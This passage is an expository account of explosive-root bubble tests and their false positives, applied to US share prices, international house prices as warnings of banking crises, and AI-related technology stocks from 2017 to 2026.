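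The longer list's matches with famous events are weak evidence that the test works. By one count that the team cites, there have been sixty financial crises since the 17th century, so a signal in almost any decade will fall near a named event. False positives can't be counted directly, because there is no list of months in which the market certainly had no bubble.

The dating rule allows about a 5% chance of a false positive at each date, so chance alone would produce roughly 67 flagged months out of the 1,332 from 1900 to 2010. The episodes in the table cover 152 months, 74 of them in the dot-com bubble. That leaves 78, against about 63 expected by chance in the remaining months. Because false positives come in runs, several of the shorter episodes could easily be noise. The booms of 1928–29 and 1986–87 are harder to dismiss, since their signals lasted almost until the crashes that followed.

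The list also changes with the settings. When the regression included three earlier changes instead of none, the BSADF found two more episodes, in 1945–46 and 1969–70.

Phillips and Shi (2018), in *Real Time Monitoring of Asset Markets*, repeated the exercise with their stricter two-year critical values, which also allow for changing volatility. They used monthly price-dividend ratios from January 1973 to July 2018, and the first month tested was November 1976. With a 5% chance of a false alarm in each two-year period, there should be about one false alarm over the 501 months tested.

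The test gave nine separate signals, which Phillips and Shi group into two bubbles and a crisis. The signal before Black Monday, previously nineteen months long, shrank to a few months in 1986 and 1987. The dot-com bubble produced isolated signals in January and May 1996 and a nearly continuous one from November 1996 to October 2000. Phillips and Shi date its start to January 1996, well before Greenspan's speech that December. An analyst who waited for a lasting signal would have had one no earlier than November, the month before the speech. The subprime signal barely changed, running from October 2008 to February 2009.

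### Why a falling market can look explosive

A positive result in a bubble test doesn't establish that prices were booming. The test detected the subprime crisis, but share prices had peaked in 2007 and were collapsing by October 2008. The signals of 1907, 1917 and 1974 also came during panics or crashes.

A made-up series shows how this happens. The price moves 100, 101, 100, 101, 100, and then falls by 3 at each step to 97, 94, 91, 88 and 85. The falls are all the same size, so nothing compounds. Yet a regression of each change on the previous price gives an estimated ρ of 1.22 and an ADF statistic of 2.1. The changes average about zero at high prices and are all −3 at low prices, so the fitted line implies that the price falls faster as it gets lower, which is explosive growth downward.

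The statistic doesn't distinguish rises from falls. Turning the series upside down switches the sign of each change and each deviation from the average, but leaves the estimated slope and its standard error unchanged. A price that hovers around 100 and then rises by 3 at each step gives the same 1.22 and 2.1.

Phillips and Shi (2019), in *Detecting Financial Collapse and Ballooning Sovereign Risk*, turned this into a general explanation. The regression contains a constant μ as well as ρ, and the size of the statistic depends on both. A bubble raises ρ above 1. In their model of a crash, ρ stays at 1 and μ becomes negative, because a run of mostly bad shocks reaches the market. They write the change in the log price as

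log P(t) − log P(t−1) = −L · b(t) + error

Here b(t) is a random number drawn uniformly between −ε and 1, with ε below 1. Most draws push the price down, but some push it up, so the fall is uneven. To match the S&P 500 from August 2007 to February 2009, they set L to 0.17 and ε to 0.63, which gives an average fall of about 3% a month.

The sign of the ADF statistic depends on a sum in which each price change is multiplied by the previous price's deviation from the window average. These deviations sum to zero, and prices before the crash are above the average, so the deviations during the crash must sum to a negative number. Multiplying them by the negative average change gives a positive contribution. Phillips and Shi prove that if the window starts in normal times and ends in the crash, the statistic grows without limit at the rate √T. If the whole window lies inside the crash, the statistic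 does not grow, because a steady fall on its own is a random walk with drift. The BSADF searches over start dates, so its window can always reach back to the calm period.

A collapse with a different shape can drive the statistic the opposite way. If a price falls quickly at first and then more slowly as it nears its old level, the largest falls follow the highest prices, and the statistic goes to minus infinity as the sample grows. The made-up bubble in the Nasdaq section collapsed this way, and its ADF statistic turned negative.

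Government bonds are a real example of the symmetry. The yield on a zero-coupon bond is minus the logarithm of its price, divided by its maturity, so a collapsing log price and a rapidly rising yield give the same statistic. Phillips and Shi (2018) tested the gap between German ten-year yields and those of Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain. The gap was explosive from October 2008 to March 2009 and from May 2010 to August 2012, during the European debt crisis.

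The theory shows that a crash can trigger the test, but not that the crashes of 1907 and 1974 did so in this way. Phillips and Shi cite the test's many detections of crises as a reason to prefer their crash model to the slowing kind. They also use the model to explain those detections, so neither independently supports the other. Another possible explanation is volatility, which usually jumps in a panic. The 2008 signal remained after they allowed for changing volatility, so volatility is unlikely to explain that signal. Their rerun began too late to check the other three.

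Whitehouse, Harvey and Leybourne, in *Real-Time Monitoring of Bubbles and Crashes*, formally test for the difference between a boom and a crash, which an analyst can usually see in the price. Their procedure monitors prices for a bubble and, after detecting one, runs a different test for the crash. They model the crash as a stationary process, which would suit a slowing fall better than it would suit the steady slide in Phillips and Shi's model.

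### What consistent dates mean in a finite sample

In a companion article, also titled *Testing for multiple bubbles* (2015), Phillips, Shi and Yu work out when the estimated dates are consistent. With the BSADF, the estimated start and end of each bubble converge on the true dates as the sample grows, provided the critical value rises at a suitable rate, as in the SADF's dating rule. The original SADF dates only the first bubble consistently, unless the analyst restarts it.

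The theorem concerns dates expressed as fractions of the sample. An error of 1% of the S&P sample is 17 months, and the error in months can grow with the sample as long as it grows more slowly than the sample does. Analysts also often keep the significance level fixed at 5%, which does not meet the theorem's condition on the critical value.

Phillips and Shi's 2019 simulations illustrate these delays. They started a crash four-fifths of the way through each series and recorded when the BSADF first signaled it, counting only signals that came after the true start. With 50 months of data, the test detected 49% of the crashes, on average between five and six months into a ten-month crash. With 200 months, it detected 88%, on average 20 months into a 40-month crash. The average delay stayed near a tenth of the sample's length. Part of the increase in months arises because a ten-month crash leaves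 no room for a later detection. The CUSUM detector detected fewer crashes, 31% to 41% of the short ones and 71% to 82% of the long ones, depending on its settings.

At an average fall of 3% a month, the price loses almost half its value during a 20-month delay. The signal was also late in the real data. Phillips and Shi date the start of the crash regime to August 2007, but the BSADF for the price-dividend ratio crossed its critical value only in October 2008, a month after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed.

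## House prices and banking crises: the explosive-root test as an early warning

The BSADF signal for American shares in October 2008 came too late to serve as a warning. House prices may suit the test better, because they move slowly and their booms can last for years. They also matter more to banks than share prices do, because banks lend against houses and lose money when prices fall and borrowers default. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas has published explosive-root tests of house prices every quarter since 2013.

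### The Dallas Fed's indicators

The Dallas Fed's *International House Price Database* now covers 26 countries, with quarterly data on house prices and disposable incomes from 1975. The bank runs the tests on inflation-adjusted ("real") house prices and on the ratio of house prices to income. It calls a market exuberant when the test statistic exceeds its 95% critical value. This does not mean that prices have departed from their fundamental value, which the test does not measure. Martínez García (2024), in *How To Spot Housing Bubbles*, compares the method to checking blood pressure for early signs of illness.

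*Episodes of Exuberance in Housing Markets* (Pavlidis, Yusupova and colleagues, 2013) sets out the method and applies it to 22 countries, with 154 quarters of data for each. The shortest window was 36 quarters, so the test could not detect episodes before about 1984. The team took critical values from 2,000 simulated random walks and ignored episodes shorter than five quarters. Rents are the closest equivalent of dividends for houses, but only 16 of the countries had consistent rent figures, so the team also compared prices with incomes.

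The GSADF test rejected a unit root in real house prices for 19 of the 22 countries, while the SADF test did so for only ten. American and Irish prices became explosive between the mid-1990s and the early 2000s. By the early to mid-2000s, prices were explosive in 18 countries, which had not happened before in the data. In the United States, the price-to-income ratio became explosive only in the early 2000s, which suggests that rising incomes explained part of the earlier rise in prices.

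The team also averaged all the countries' BSADF statistics in each quarter. Housing markets share many shocks, so the 22 series contain less information than 22 independent ones would. To allow for this, each simulated quarter used every country's errors from the same real quarter. The average was above its critical value from about 2000 to 2006 and fell back before the recession of 2008–09.

An official who had these results in 2004 would have had several years' warning. But the paper first appeared in December 2013, and Phillips and colleagues devised the GSADF test only after house prices had peaked.

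### An alarm in real time

During the pandemic, the test could be tried without hindsight. In March 2022, Coulter, Grossman and colleagues reported in *Real-time market monitoring finds signs of brewing U.S. housing bubble* that American house prices had been explosive for more than five consecutive quarters, up to the third quarter of 2021. Prices were also explosive in 14 of the 25 countries then in the database, though not necessarily for as long.

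The American price-to-income ratio was close to but below its threshold. Coulter and colleagues warned that temporary pandemic payments had raised incomes, which might be obscuring a problem. They also used data up to 2019 to estimate how the price-to-rent ratio depended on incomes, rents and interest rates. The part of the ratio that these factors did not explain became explosive in 2021. They did not expect a repeat of the 2008 crisis, because heavy borrowing did not seem to be driving the boom. In June, Martínez García told Fortune (2022) that "this might be a housing bubble."

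American price growth began to cool in mid-2022, but no crash followed. Martínez García later called the worldwide boom intense but short-lived. Price-to-income ratios had become explosive in only four countries: Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Portugal. Global real house prices were falling by 0.7% a year in the third quarter of 2025 but were still 3% above their pre-pandemic level, according to the BIS, an international organisation of central banks.

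In May 2026, Martínez García and Pavlidis found in *U.S. housing* that overvaluation had largely disappeared in a group of 11 other countries, while American prices were still high relative to rents and interest rates. They expected subdued growth, not a collapse. Their assessment compares the level of prices with a benchmark, so it does not depend on whether prices are still explosive.

House price growth was unusual in 2022, as the test indicated, but no banking crisis followed. Martínez García credits lending rules that restrained borrowing. If officials respond to a warning and prevent a crisis, the warning will look like a false alarm in later records.

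The test was also slow to give a warning. The Dallas Fed publishes its data with a three-month lag, and an episode must last at least five quarters to count, so it is confirmed about 18 months after it starts. *Bubble thought* (Martínez García and Pavlidis, 2025) looks instead for explosive behavior in the accumulated errors of households' price forecasts. In a rational bubble, households allow for a possible crash and so keep underestimating price growth while the boom lasts. This measure suggests that the public warning came too late, because American exuberance had ended by September 2021, six months earlier. The measure also identified an episode in 2016–18 that had attracted little attention.

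Data revisions add to the uncertainty. When a country's figures are late, the Dallas Fed fills the gap with its own forecasts and replaces them later. A revision of Norway's national accounts at the end of 2025 changed the country's real house price series as far back as 2009.

### Scoring the alarms against banking crises

In *Can bubble theory foresee banking crises?* (2018), Virtanen, Tölö and colleagues evaluated explosive-root alarms in 15 European countries from 1980 to 2012. They applied the BSADF to measures of credit, debt payments, house prices and share prices, with a minimum window of 24 quarters. They removed signals from falling series because a price collapse can also trigger the test. The European Systemic Risk Board published an earlier version of the paper, *Use of unit root methods in early warning of financial crises*, in 2017.

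An alarm counted as correct if a crisis began five to twelve quarters later. The table gives results for the usual 5% critical value. "Missed" is the share of quarters in that pre-crisis period that had no alarm, and "false" is the share of calm quarters that had one.

| Series tested | Missed, 1980–2012 | False, 1980–2012 | Missed, 2003–2012 | False, 2003–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank credit relative to GDP | 16% | 29% | 7% | 46% |
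| Household debt payments relative to income | 35% | 15% | 25% | 25% |
| House prices relative to income | 39% | 19% | 13% | 60% |
| Real house prices | 28% | 32% | 4% | 70% |
| Real share prices | 76% | 15% | 81% | 7% |

The test is set to flag 5% of random walks as explosive, but credit can grow explosively for years without a banking crisis, so most of the false alarm rates are far above 5%. The scoring rule also counted many alarms in the later period as false because they came too early. Credit and house prices became explosive in the early 2000s, more than three years before the crises of 2007–09. All the crises in the later period belonged to this one international wave, so the results are a poor guide to how the test would perform in a different kind of crisis.

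Even a fairly accurate indicator gives mostly false alarms when crises are rare. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 quarters fall in pre-crisis periods. If the test of house prices relative to income performed as it did in 1980–2012, it would give 61 correct alarms and 171 false ones. An alarm would raise the estimated chance of a crisis from 10% to about 26%, which might justify examining banks more closely but would hardly justify forecasting a crisis.

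Virtanen and colleagues also counted whole episodes. In this count, an alarm had to last for a minimum number of quarters, with a break of at most one quarter, and a crisis had to begin within five years.

| Series tested | Crises in the data | Predicted / false, after 6 quarters | Predicted / false, after 10 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank credit relative to GDP | 17 | 17 / 18 | 17 / 10 |
| Household debt payments relative to income | 11 | 9 / 4 | 7 / 3 |
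| House prices relative to income | 14 | 10 / 8 | 7 / 4 |
| Real house prices | 14 | 11 / 15 | 9 / 10 |
| Real share prices | 16 | 2 / 13 | 1 / 1 |

Bank credit gave a lasting alarm before every crisis, but at the shorter duration it gave about as many false alarms as correct ones. Share prices were almost useless as a warning. This difference makes economic sense, because a fall in share prices harms banks less when investors have not borrowed to buy the shares.

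The team measured each alarm's lead time as the delay at which it best predicted the start of a crisis. This lead time was ten quarters for house prices relative to income, nine for bank credit relative to GDP and five for the total debt payments of households and companies. Credit and house prices usually seem to accelerate before debt payments do.

Combining series worked better than using house prices alone. One version raised an alarm when at least two of these four series were explosive: bank credit, debt payments, house prices relative to income, and share prices. In 2003–2012 it missed 14% of pre-crisis quarters and gave false alarms in 26% of calm ones.

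In *Bubbles and crises*, Anundsen and colleagues (2016) instead used the test in a logit model, which converts several indicators into a probability of crisis, for 20 rich countries from 1975 to 2014. Explosive behavior in house prices and credit was one input among many, so the results do not give a separate hit rate for the test. The estimated probability of a crisis rose markedly when explosive house prices coincided with high household debt. Both studies suggest that an explosive price is more dangerous when borrowed money supports it.

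### Comparison with a simple price rule

A large price rise might be an equally good warning, so these results don't show that the regressions are worth running. In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2019) searched American share prices since the 1920s for industries that had gained at least 100% in two years, both in absolute terms and relative to the market. Of the 40 cases they found, 21 lost at least 40% at some point in the following two years. After gains of 150%, about 80% had such a loss. Average returns after the rises were not unusually low, however, because many of the other industries kept climbing.

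The 21 out of 40 isn't directly comparable to the scores for banking crises, because a crash in one industry's shares is a different event. Virtanen and colleagues provide a closer comparison. For most series, their benchmark raised an alarm when growth over two years passed a threshold based on past crises. They compared the methods by the probability that a randomly chosen pre-crisis quarter looks more alarming than a randomly chosen calm one. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect indicator scores 1.

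For house prices relative to income, the simple growth rule scored higher than the explosive-root test, at 0.82 against 0.77 over the whole period and 0.71 against 0.60 in 2003–2012. For bank credit relative to GDP, both scored 0.83 over the whole period, but the explosive-root test scored higher in 2003–2012, at 0.80 against 0.76. None of the whole-period differences was statistically significant.

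Virtanen and colleagues conclude that the explosive-root test held up better in the later period. It averaged 0.68 over all fifteen series, against 0.64 for the benchmark. But that lead comes entirely from two series, the debt payments of companies and of all borrowers, where the benchmark scored about 0.41. Without them, both methods average 0.68. For those two series, the benchmark also used the level of debt payments instead of their growth, so they don't compare the explosive-root test with a growth rule.

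The test's practical advantage is that it can be used without data on past crises. A growth rule needs a threshold, which is usually chosen from past cases, whereas the test's conventional 5% critical value worked about as well as one tuned on data from 1980 to 1999.

These scores also depend on what counts as a crisis. The main crisis list left out Austria, Belgium and Italy in 2008, although their banks had considerable losses. When Virtanen and colleagues used the dates in another well-known list to "predict" those in their own, the score was only about 0.73, so an indicator that scored close to 1 would be suspicious.

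### The cost of testing every month

An analyst who tests one country every quarter at the 5% level will falsely flag two quarters per decade on average if the series is always a random walk. With monthly tests, the average is six months per decade. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive in ten years would be 87% with quarterly tests and 99.8% with monthly ones. The tests use overlapping windows of data, which lowers that chance but not the average number of flagged dates.

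In a typical quarter, the test would flag about one of the 25 countries by chance alone. In 2021 it flagged 14, which is far more, although they were not independent signals.

The whole-sample GSADF avoids the problem by setting a higher threshold. Pavlidis and colleagues used a minimum window close to a fifth of the sample. With a window of a fifth, the 5% critical value in large samples is about 1.4 for a single date and 1.9 for the highest statistic at any date. If the highest statistic in a series were 1.6, that date would therefore count as explosive on its own, even though the series as a whole showed no significant evidence of a bubble. For this reason, Virtanen and colleagues advise analysts to ignore short, isolated signals.

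The evidence for a house-price bubble in Rio de Janeiro is borderline. *Testing for rational speculative bubbles in the Brazilian residential real-estate market* (de Oliveira and Almeida, 2014) dated a bubble in the city's price-to-rent ratio from mid-2010 to mid-2012, using monthly data that began only in December 2007 and a minimum window of 12 months. The GSADF statistic was 1.92, which was significant at the 10% level but below the 5% critical value of 2.18. The SADF statistic exceeded its 5% critical value by less than 0.01. In São Paulo, the GSADF statistic was 4.14, so the result did not depend on the choice of threshold.

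### Fewer false alarms, later warnings

A crude solution is to make each test stricter. Keeping the chance of any false positive across 40 independent quarterly tests at 5% requires a false positive rate of 0.13% per test. For a standard normal statistic, this raises the threshold from 1.64 to about 3.0. If a bubble raised the statistic by 0.3 a quarter, the alarm would come four or five quarters later. This correction is too strict when the tests use overlapping windows.

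Phillips and Shi's two-year critical values account for the overlap. They come from wild-bootstrap series, each long enough for one minimum window plus two more years of monitoring. The critical value is set so that the highest BSADF statistic in those two years exceeds it in only 5% of the series.

The 5% chance of a false alarm then applies only to a two-year period. Over five independent two-year periods, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 23%. An analyst can extend the control period to ten years, but this raises the threshold again.

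For the S&P 500, the two-year critical values produced a lasting dot-com signal 16 months later than separate critical values for each date did. The second analysis also used a much shorter history, so the stricter threshold may not explain the whole delay.

*Real-Time Monitoring for Explosive Financial Bubbles* (Astill and colleagues, 2018) uses the test statistic's highest value in a training period as the alarm threshold, which avoids the need to simulate one. If there is no bubble and the market's behavior does not change, the highest value across the training and monitoring periods is about equally likely to fall on any date. After n years of training and m years of monitoring, the chance of a false alarm is therefore roughly m/(n + m).

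With 20 years of training data, this gives a rate of 5% after one year of monitoring, 20% after five and 33% after ten. To keep the rate at 5% for a decade, the analyst would need 190 years of training data. The Dallas Fed's half-century of house prices would keep it there for less than three years. An undetected bubble in the training period would also raise the threshold and delay or prevent later alarms.

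Waiting for a signal to persist is simpler, but it can miss crises and delay the warning. When Virtanen and colleagues required ten consecutive quarters instead of six, false alarms from bank credit fell from 18 to ten, with no fewer crises predicted. For house prices relative to income, false alarms fell from eight to four, but crises predicted also fell, from ten to seven. Explosive growth in house prices began about ten quarters before a crisis on average, so a ten-quarter wait would use up the average warning time.

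## AI shares from 2017 to 2026: disputed bubbles and false positives

Analysts can check their warnings against past banking crises, but the boom in AI shares has no comparable record yet. The three research groups that tested AI shares for explosive roots disagree about whether there was a bubble. They used closely related tests on many of the same shares, and most of their disagreement comes from their choices of sample, threshold and null hypothesis.

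### Three verdicts on one rally

Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025), in *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom*, applied the GSADF and BSADF tests, with the usual unit-root null, to the Nasdaq and the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) from January 2017 to January 2025. For individual shares they controlled for market and industry movements, so that a general rise in technology shares would not count as seven separate bubbles. They still found bubbles in the index and in all seven shares. From December 2022, when generative AI had just reached the public, bubbles persisted in the index and in every share except Apple. Their follow-up, *From Innovation to Speculation* (2026), reported clear signs of exuberance in most of the seven, concentrated in a few companies such as Nvidia, and warned that index funds are less safely diversified than many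 investors assume.

Sarkar and Wells tested daily prices from 2018 to 2026. They added four companies from the chip industry (TSMC, Broadcom, ASML and Micron) and the software firm Palantir to the seven. Their null hypothesis is that the price has a unit root but its volatility may change over time. For 2022–2026 they classified six of the twelve shares as exuberant, while the original SADF method classified eleven. For 2018–2020 they classified one of eleven shares (Tesla) as exuberant, while the original method classified ten. They found no exuberance in the Nasdaq from 2020 to 2026.

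Chen and colleagues used the logarithm of the inflation-adjusted Nasdaq, with 611 monthly observations from 1975 to 2025. They subtracted the part of the price that technology data could explain and tested the remainder. For the AI years the test statistic was −0.28, far below the 10% critical value of 1.81. They also tested the seven shares over histories of 14 to 36 years, before and after removing the part of each price that the company's sales and research spending could explain.

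| Share | Basele and colleagues, Dec 2022–Jan 2025 | Original SADF, 2022–26 | Sarkar and Wells, 2022–26 | Chen and colleagues, before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Apple | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
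| Tesla | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The last two columns show whether the test rejected a unit root at the 10% level anywhere in the share's history, so a "yes" may reflect an episode outside the AI boom. Apple's adjusted episodes fall in the early to mid-2000s, and Tesla's fall in 2020 and 2021.

No share has the same result in every column. The apparent agreement on Alphabet is partly a coincidence, because Sarkar and Wells date its bubble from October 2025, nine months after the sample of Basele and colleagues ended. The dates match better for Nvidia. Sarkar and Wells place its episode between November 2023 and September 2024 in one passage and between January and August 2024 in another. The unadjusted test of Chen and colleagues finds Nvidia explosive for much of the period from January 2024 to March 2026.

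The studies differ less in their estimated roots than in their conclusions. Basele and colleagues found mildly explosive growth in Nvidia and Tesla for 2017–2021, but all the roots in both of their periods were also consistent with values extremely close to 1. Econometricians call such a root local to unity, because its distance from 1 is inversely proportional to the length of the sample. With 100 observations it might be 1.01, compared with 1.063 in the earlier example of a mildly explosive root. Sarkar and Wells estimated a ρ above 1 for eleven of their twelve shares in 2022–2026, but the 95% confidence interval excluded 1 only for Micron. When roots are this close to 1, small differences in method can change the conclusion.

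### Windows that cannot isolate the rally

Chen and colleagues also ran the ordinary test on the Nasdaq, without correcting for volatility or technology. Over the half-century to 2025, it flagged only November 1999 to March 2000. It found no AI-era signal for the technology adjustment to remove, so the corrections do not explain the negative results for the index.

The length of the windows is a more likely explanation. With 611 months of data, the usual rule gave Chen and colleagues a minimum window of 50 months. A 50-month window that ends in December 2025 starts in November 2021, so it includes most of the 2022 decline as well as the rally that began in October 2022. Windows that end earlier also start earlier, so none covers the rally alone, and a collapse early in a window can keep the test from detecting a later boom.

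Sarkar and Wells face the same difficulty for another reason. Their method allows for only one bubble per series and starts every window at the first observation. Their Nasdaq series begins in 2020, so every window that reaches the AI rally also contains the pandemic crash, the rebound and the 2022 fall.

For the eight years that Basele and colleagues covered, the usual rule would give a minimum window of 19 months with monthly data, 41 weeks with weekly data or about 100 trading days with daily data. Any of these is short enough to isolate the rally, but a steady recovery from a slump can also look explosive in a short window. The three results for the index are less contradictory than they seem, because only one of the tests is likely to have isolated the rally.

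### Changing volatility and higher thresholds

AI shares swing widely around earnings reports and product launches, and large swings can resemble explosive growth. For example, a random walk might have steps with a typical size of 1 for 80 days and 5 for the next 20. It would typically move about 9 units from its starting point in the first 80 days, then about 22 units up or down in the last 20. The series would quickly leave its earlier range, although its movements are not self-reinforcing.

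Harvey and colleagues designed the wild bootstrap for this kind of permanent shift. In large samples, it brings the false positive rate back to the stated 5%. When they applied it to commodity prices, the evidence for bubbles became considerably weaker.

Sarkar and Wells mainly used new thresholds instead. In large samples, their statistic has the same distribution as the ordinary one. They simulated random walks with changing volatility, took the value that 10% of the statistics exceeded, and approximated it by log(n)/10, where n is the number of observations so far. After 1,000 days this is 0.69, compared with 0.02 under the original dating rule. They also count an episode only if the statistic stays above the threshold for two consecutive months.

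The episode ends when the statistic stays below log(n)/2 for a month. This exit threshold, derived from simulated bubbles, is 3.45 after 1,000 days, five times the entry threshold. An episode can therefore end while the statistic is still far above the level needed to start one. Sarkar and Wells describe the end of Nvidia's episode in September 2024 as a collapse, but the share price reached $147 that November, up from about $18 in January 2023.

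Their simulations suggest that the thresholds matter more than the treatment of volatility. With constant volatility, their method identified the start of a bubble in 81% to 83% of the simulated series, 6 to 9 percentage points more than the original SADF. With changing volatility, the advantage was only 3.5 to 7 points. It should have been larger there if the method's main benefit were robustness to volatility.

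The theory also doesn't cover the permanent shifts in volatility that Harvey and colleagues studied. One of its conditions is that the average variance since the start of the sample settles quickly at its final value. If the variance is 1 in the first half of the data and 4 in the second, the average is 1 at the halfway point and 2.5 at the end, so the condition fails. The theory does cover volatility that rises and fades, even slowly.

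Sarkar and Wells argue that the original SADF can't be right because it finds bubbles in nearly every share in every period. Their suspicion is reasonable, but other features of their comparison may have contributed to this result. They used significance tests to choose how many earlier price changes to include in the regression, a procedure that Phillips and colleagues advise against because it produces many false positives. Their equations also use prices rather than their logarithms. If the tests did too, a share whose price grew by a steady percentage would count as explosive.

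They also cite the match between their dates and company news as support. Nvidia's episode began just after surprisingly good earnings in November 2023 and intensified after the next results in February 2024. The match suggests that the dates are meaningful, but it is poor evidence for a speculative bubble, because unexpectedly high profits are a good reason for a share to rise.

### Momentum in price changes

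Autocorrelated errors, in which one period's shock helps predict the next, can also cause false positives. Suppose each price change equals half the previous change plus a new shock. A shock of 1 then raises the price by 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, for a total of 2, so prices keep rising for a while after a rise. If a regression omits the earlier changes, this continued rise shows up as an effect of the high price level, which raises the estimate of ρ even though the series still has a unit root.

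The standard solution is to include earlier changes in the regression, but too few leave some of the momentum in, and each extra one uses up information, which is already scarce in a short window. Pedersen and Schütte (2020), in *Testing for explosive bubbles in the presence of autocorrelated innovations*, found false positive rates far from the stated level both when they fixed the number in advance and when they let a standard criterion choose it. They proposed a sieve bootstrap, which fits an autoregression to the observed changes, resamples what the autoregression can't predict, and builds artificial series with the same momentum. This brought the rates close to the stated level with little loss of power. With this method, the evidence of bubbles in OECD countries' house prices was generally weaker than earlier studies had reported.

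The basic wild bootstrap uses random multipliers, which preserve the timing of large changes but remove any momentum from one change to the next. Resampling from the whole period preserves that momentum but scatters the turbulent days. Tests on daily AI share prices may need to account for both momentum and the timing of turbulent days.

Monschang and Wilfling (2021) compared the tests in *Sup-ADF-style bubble-detection methods under test*, using simulated prices with typical features of share markets, including the leverage effect, in which volatility rises more after a fall in prices than after an equal gain. Both the SADF and the GSADF had substantial size distortions. They also had very little power against many bubbles that produced realistic price paths, so a negative result can be as unreliable as a positive one. In 45 years of Nasdaq data, the estimated bubble dates changed with the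 frequency of the observations, so a study of daily prices and one of monthly prices could date bubbles differently for that reason alone.

### How a new technology can imitate a bubble

A test with perfect corrections for volatility and momentum can still mistake accelerating fundamentals for a bubble. Chen and colleagues start from a share whose dividends grow at a steady average rate. A new technology adds extra growth, which rises from zero to a peak while the economy adopts it and then fades to zero. This is the hump-shaped technology shock. If h(t) is the extra growth in year t and q is the discount factor, the logarithm of the price-dividend ratio exceeds its normal value by

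V(t) = h(t+1) + q · h(t+2) + q² · h(t+3) + …

Suppose investors know from year 0 that a technology will add 2, 4, 6, 4 and 2 percentage points to dividend growth in years 11 to 15, and that q is 0.95. The table uses hundredths of a natural-log unit, each roughly 1%.

| Year | Extra dividend growth | Price-dividend ratio above normal (V) | Price above its old path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
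| 5 | 0 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| 11 | 2 | 15.0 | 17.0 |
| 12 | 4 | 11.6 | 17.6 |
| 13 | 6 | 5.9 | 17.9 |
| 14 | 4 | 2.0 | 18.0 |
| 15 | 2 | 0 | 18.0 |

The technology adds nothing to dividends up to year 10, but V still grows by a factor of 1/0.95 each year, or about 5.3%, because the payoff is getting closer. A rational bubble grows at the same rate. Once the extra dividends arrive, the price-dividend ratio drops back to normal within five years. A chart of the ratio would show a slow boom and a fast crash, although there was no bubble and the price never fell below its old path.

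When adoption takes much longer than investors effectively look ahead, more of the acceleration comes during adoption. The extra growth then increases each year, so the log price curves upward. Removing a linear trend doesn't remove this curve, and the GSADF test searches for the window in which it is most pronounced. Chen and colleagues prove that if adoption takes up a fixed share of the sample, the false positive rate for detrended log prices approaches 100% as the sample grows, however small the shock.

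### How large the technology shock has to be

The false positive rates of 93% and 100% come from 300-period simulations in which the extra dividend growth rises and then falls linearly over 120 periods. Extra growth therefore averages half its peak during adoption, which makes it possible to calculate the technology's total contribution to dividends. The last two columns give the share of bubble-free series that the test flagged at the 5% level.

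| Peak extra growth per period | Dividends multiplied by | False positives, detrended log price | False positives, log price-dividend ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 3.3 | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| 4% | 11 | 9.5% | 8.5% |
| 6% | 37 | 20.5% | 29.5% |
| 8% | 122 | 34.0% | 64.0% |
| 10% | 403 | 56.5% | 91.5% |
| 14% | 4,447 | 91.0% | 100% |

The 93% figure assumes a peak of 15%, at which the technology multiplies dividends by about 8,100. Chen and colleagues call this peak conservative because earnings at the Magnificent Seven grew by 30% to 50% in 2023–2024, but two exceptional years are weak evidence for a boom that lasts 120 periods. For the late 1990s they suggest a peak of about 7%, which would still multiply dividends by 67 and would put the false positive rate between 20% and 64%, depending on the series.

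A technology that roughly tripled dividends would barely affect the test in this setup. Faster adoption with the same total effect might distort the test more, but the table can't show whether it would because the length of adoption is fixed. The shape of the hump matters less. At a peak of 8%, three smoother humps gave false positive rates of up to 40% for detrended log prices, compared with 34% for the straight-sided hump.

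The false positive rates also depend strongly on other assumptions. With a peak of 15%, raising the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.97, the value that Chen and colleagues give for American shares, lowers the rate for detrended log prices to 88%, and a factor of 0.99 lowers it to 42%. Uncertainty raises the rate, because good news makes prices jump when investors have to learn how much the technology will be worth. In a simulation with a peak of 4%, the highest level of uncertainty raised the rate for the price-dividend ratio from 10% to 29%.

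Subtracting the technology component brings the rates back to 4.5% and 2% in every row of the table. But the simulation subtracts the exact component, which analysts of real prices cannot observe.

Even exact knowledge doesn't guarantee a prompt alarm. In one simulated series, chosen to illustrate the method, technology began to lift prices in period 50 and a true bubble ran from period 100 to 200. The ordinary test raised a false alarm in period 59. After the adjustment, the test raised its first alarm in period 184, 16 periods before the bubble ended.

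### What the technology adjustment can hide

For real prices, Chen and colleagues estimated the technology component by regressing the log Nasdaq on investment in information technology, patents granted, and total factor productivity (the part of output that labor and capital don't explain). They fitted the regression to data from 2006–2019, assuming those years contained no bubble, and used it to predict prices for 2020–2025. The actual index was on average 17% below the prediction. It rose furthest above the prediction in July 2023, by about 4%.

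These numbers don't rule out a bubble, because a boom can also raise the technology measures. High share prices make it cheaper for companies to raise money, and some of that money pays for data centers and research. The predicted price then rises along with the bubble, and subtracting it removes part of the bubble that the test is meant to detect.

The regression's coefficients show roughly how strong this effect could be. In the AI-era regression, each 1% of additional IT investment is associated with a price about 2.1% higher. Suppose a bubble lifts share prices by 10% and companies respond by investing 3% more. The predicted price then rises by about 6.4%, leaving a little over a third of the bubble in the tested series. If investment rose by 4.7%, none would remain. In the dot-com regression the coefficient was 0.46, so the same 3% response would leave about 86% of the bubble.

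Chen and colleagues therefore accept a rejection of the unit root even if the boom raised the technology measures and they absorbed part of the bubble, because the true bubble was then larger than the remainder. They take a failure to reject as showing only that the remainder was not explosive. They found no sign that share returns predicted the technology measures during the AI boom, but this check used about three years of monthly data and could easily have missed a slow response.

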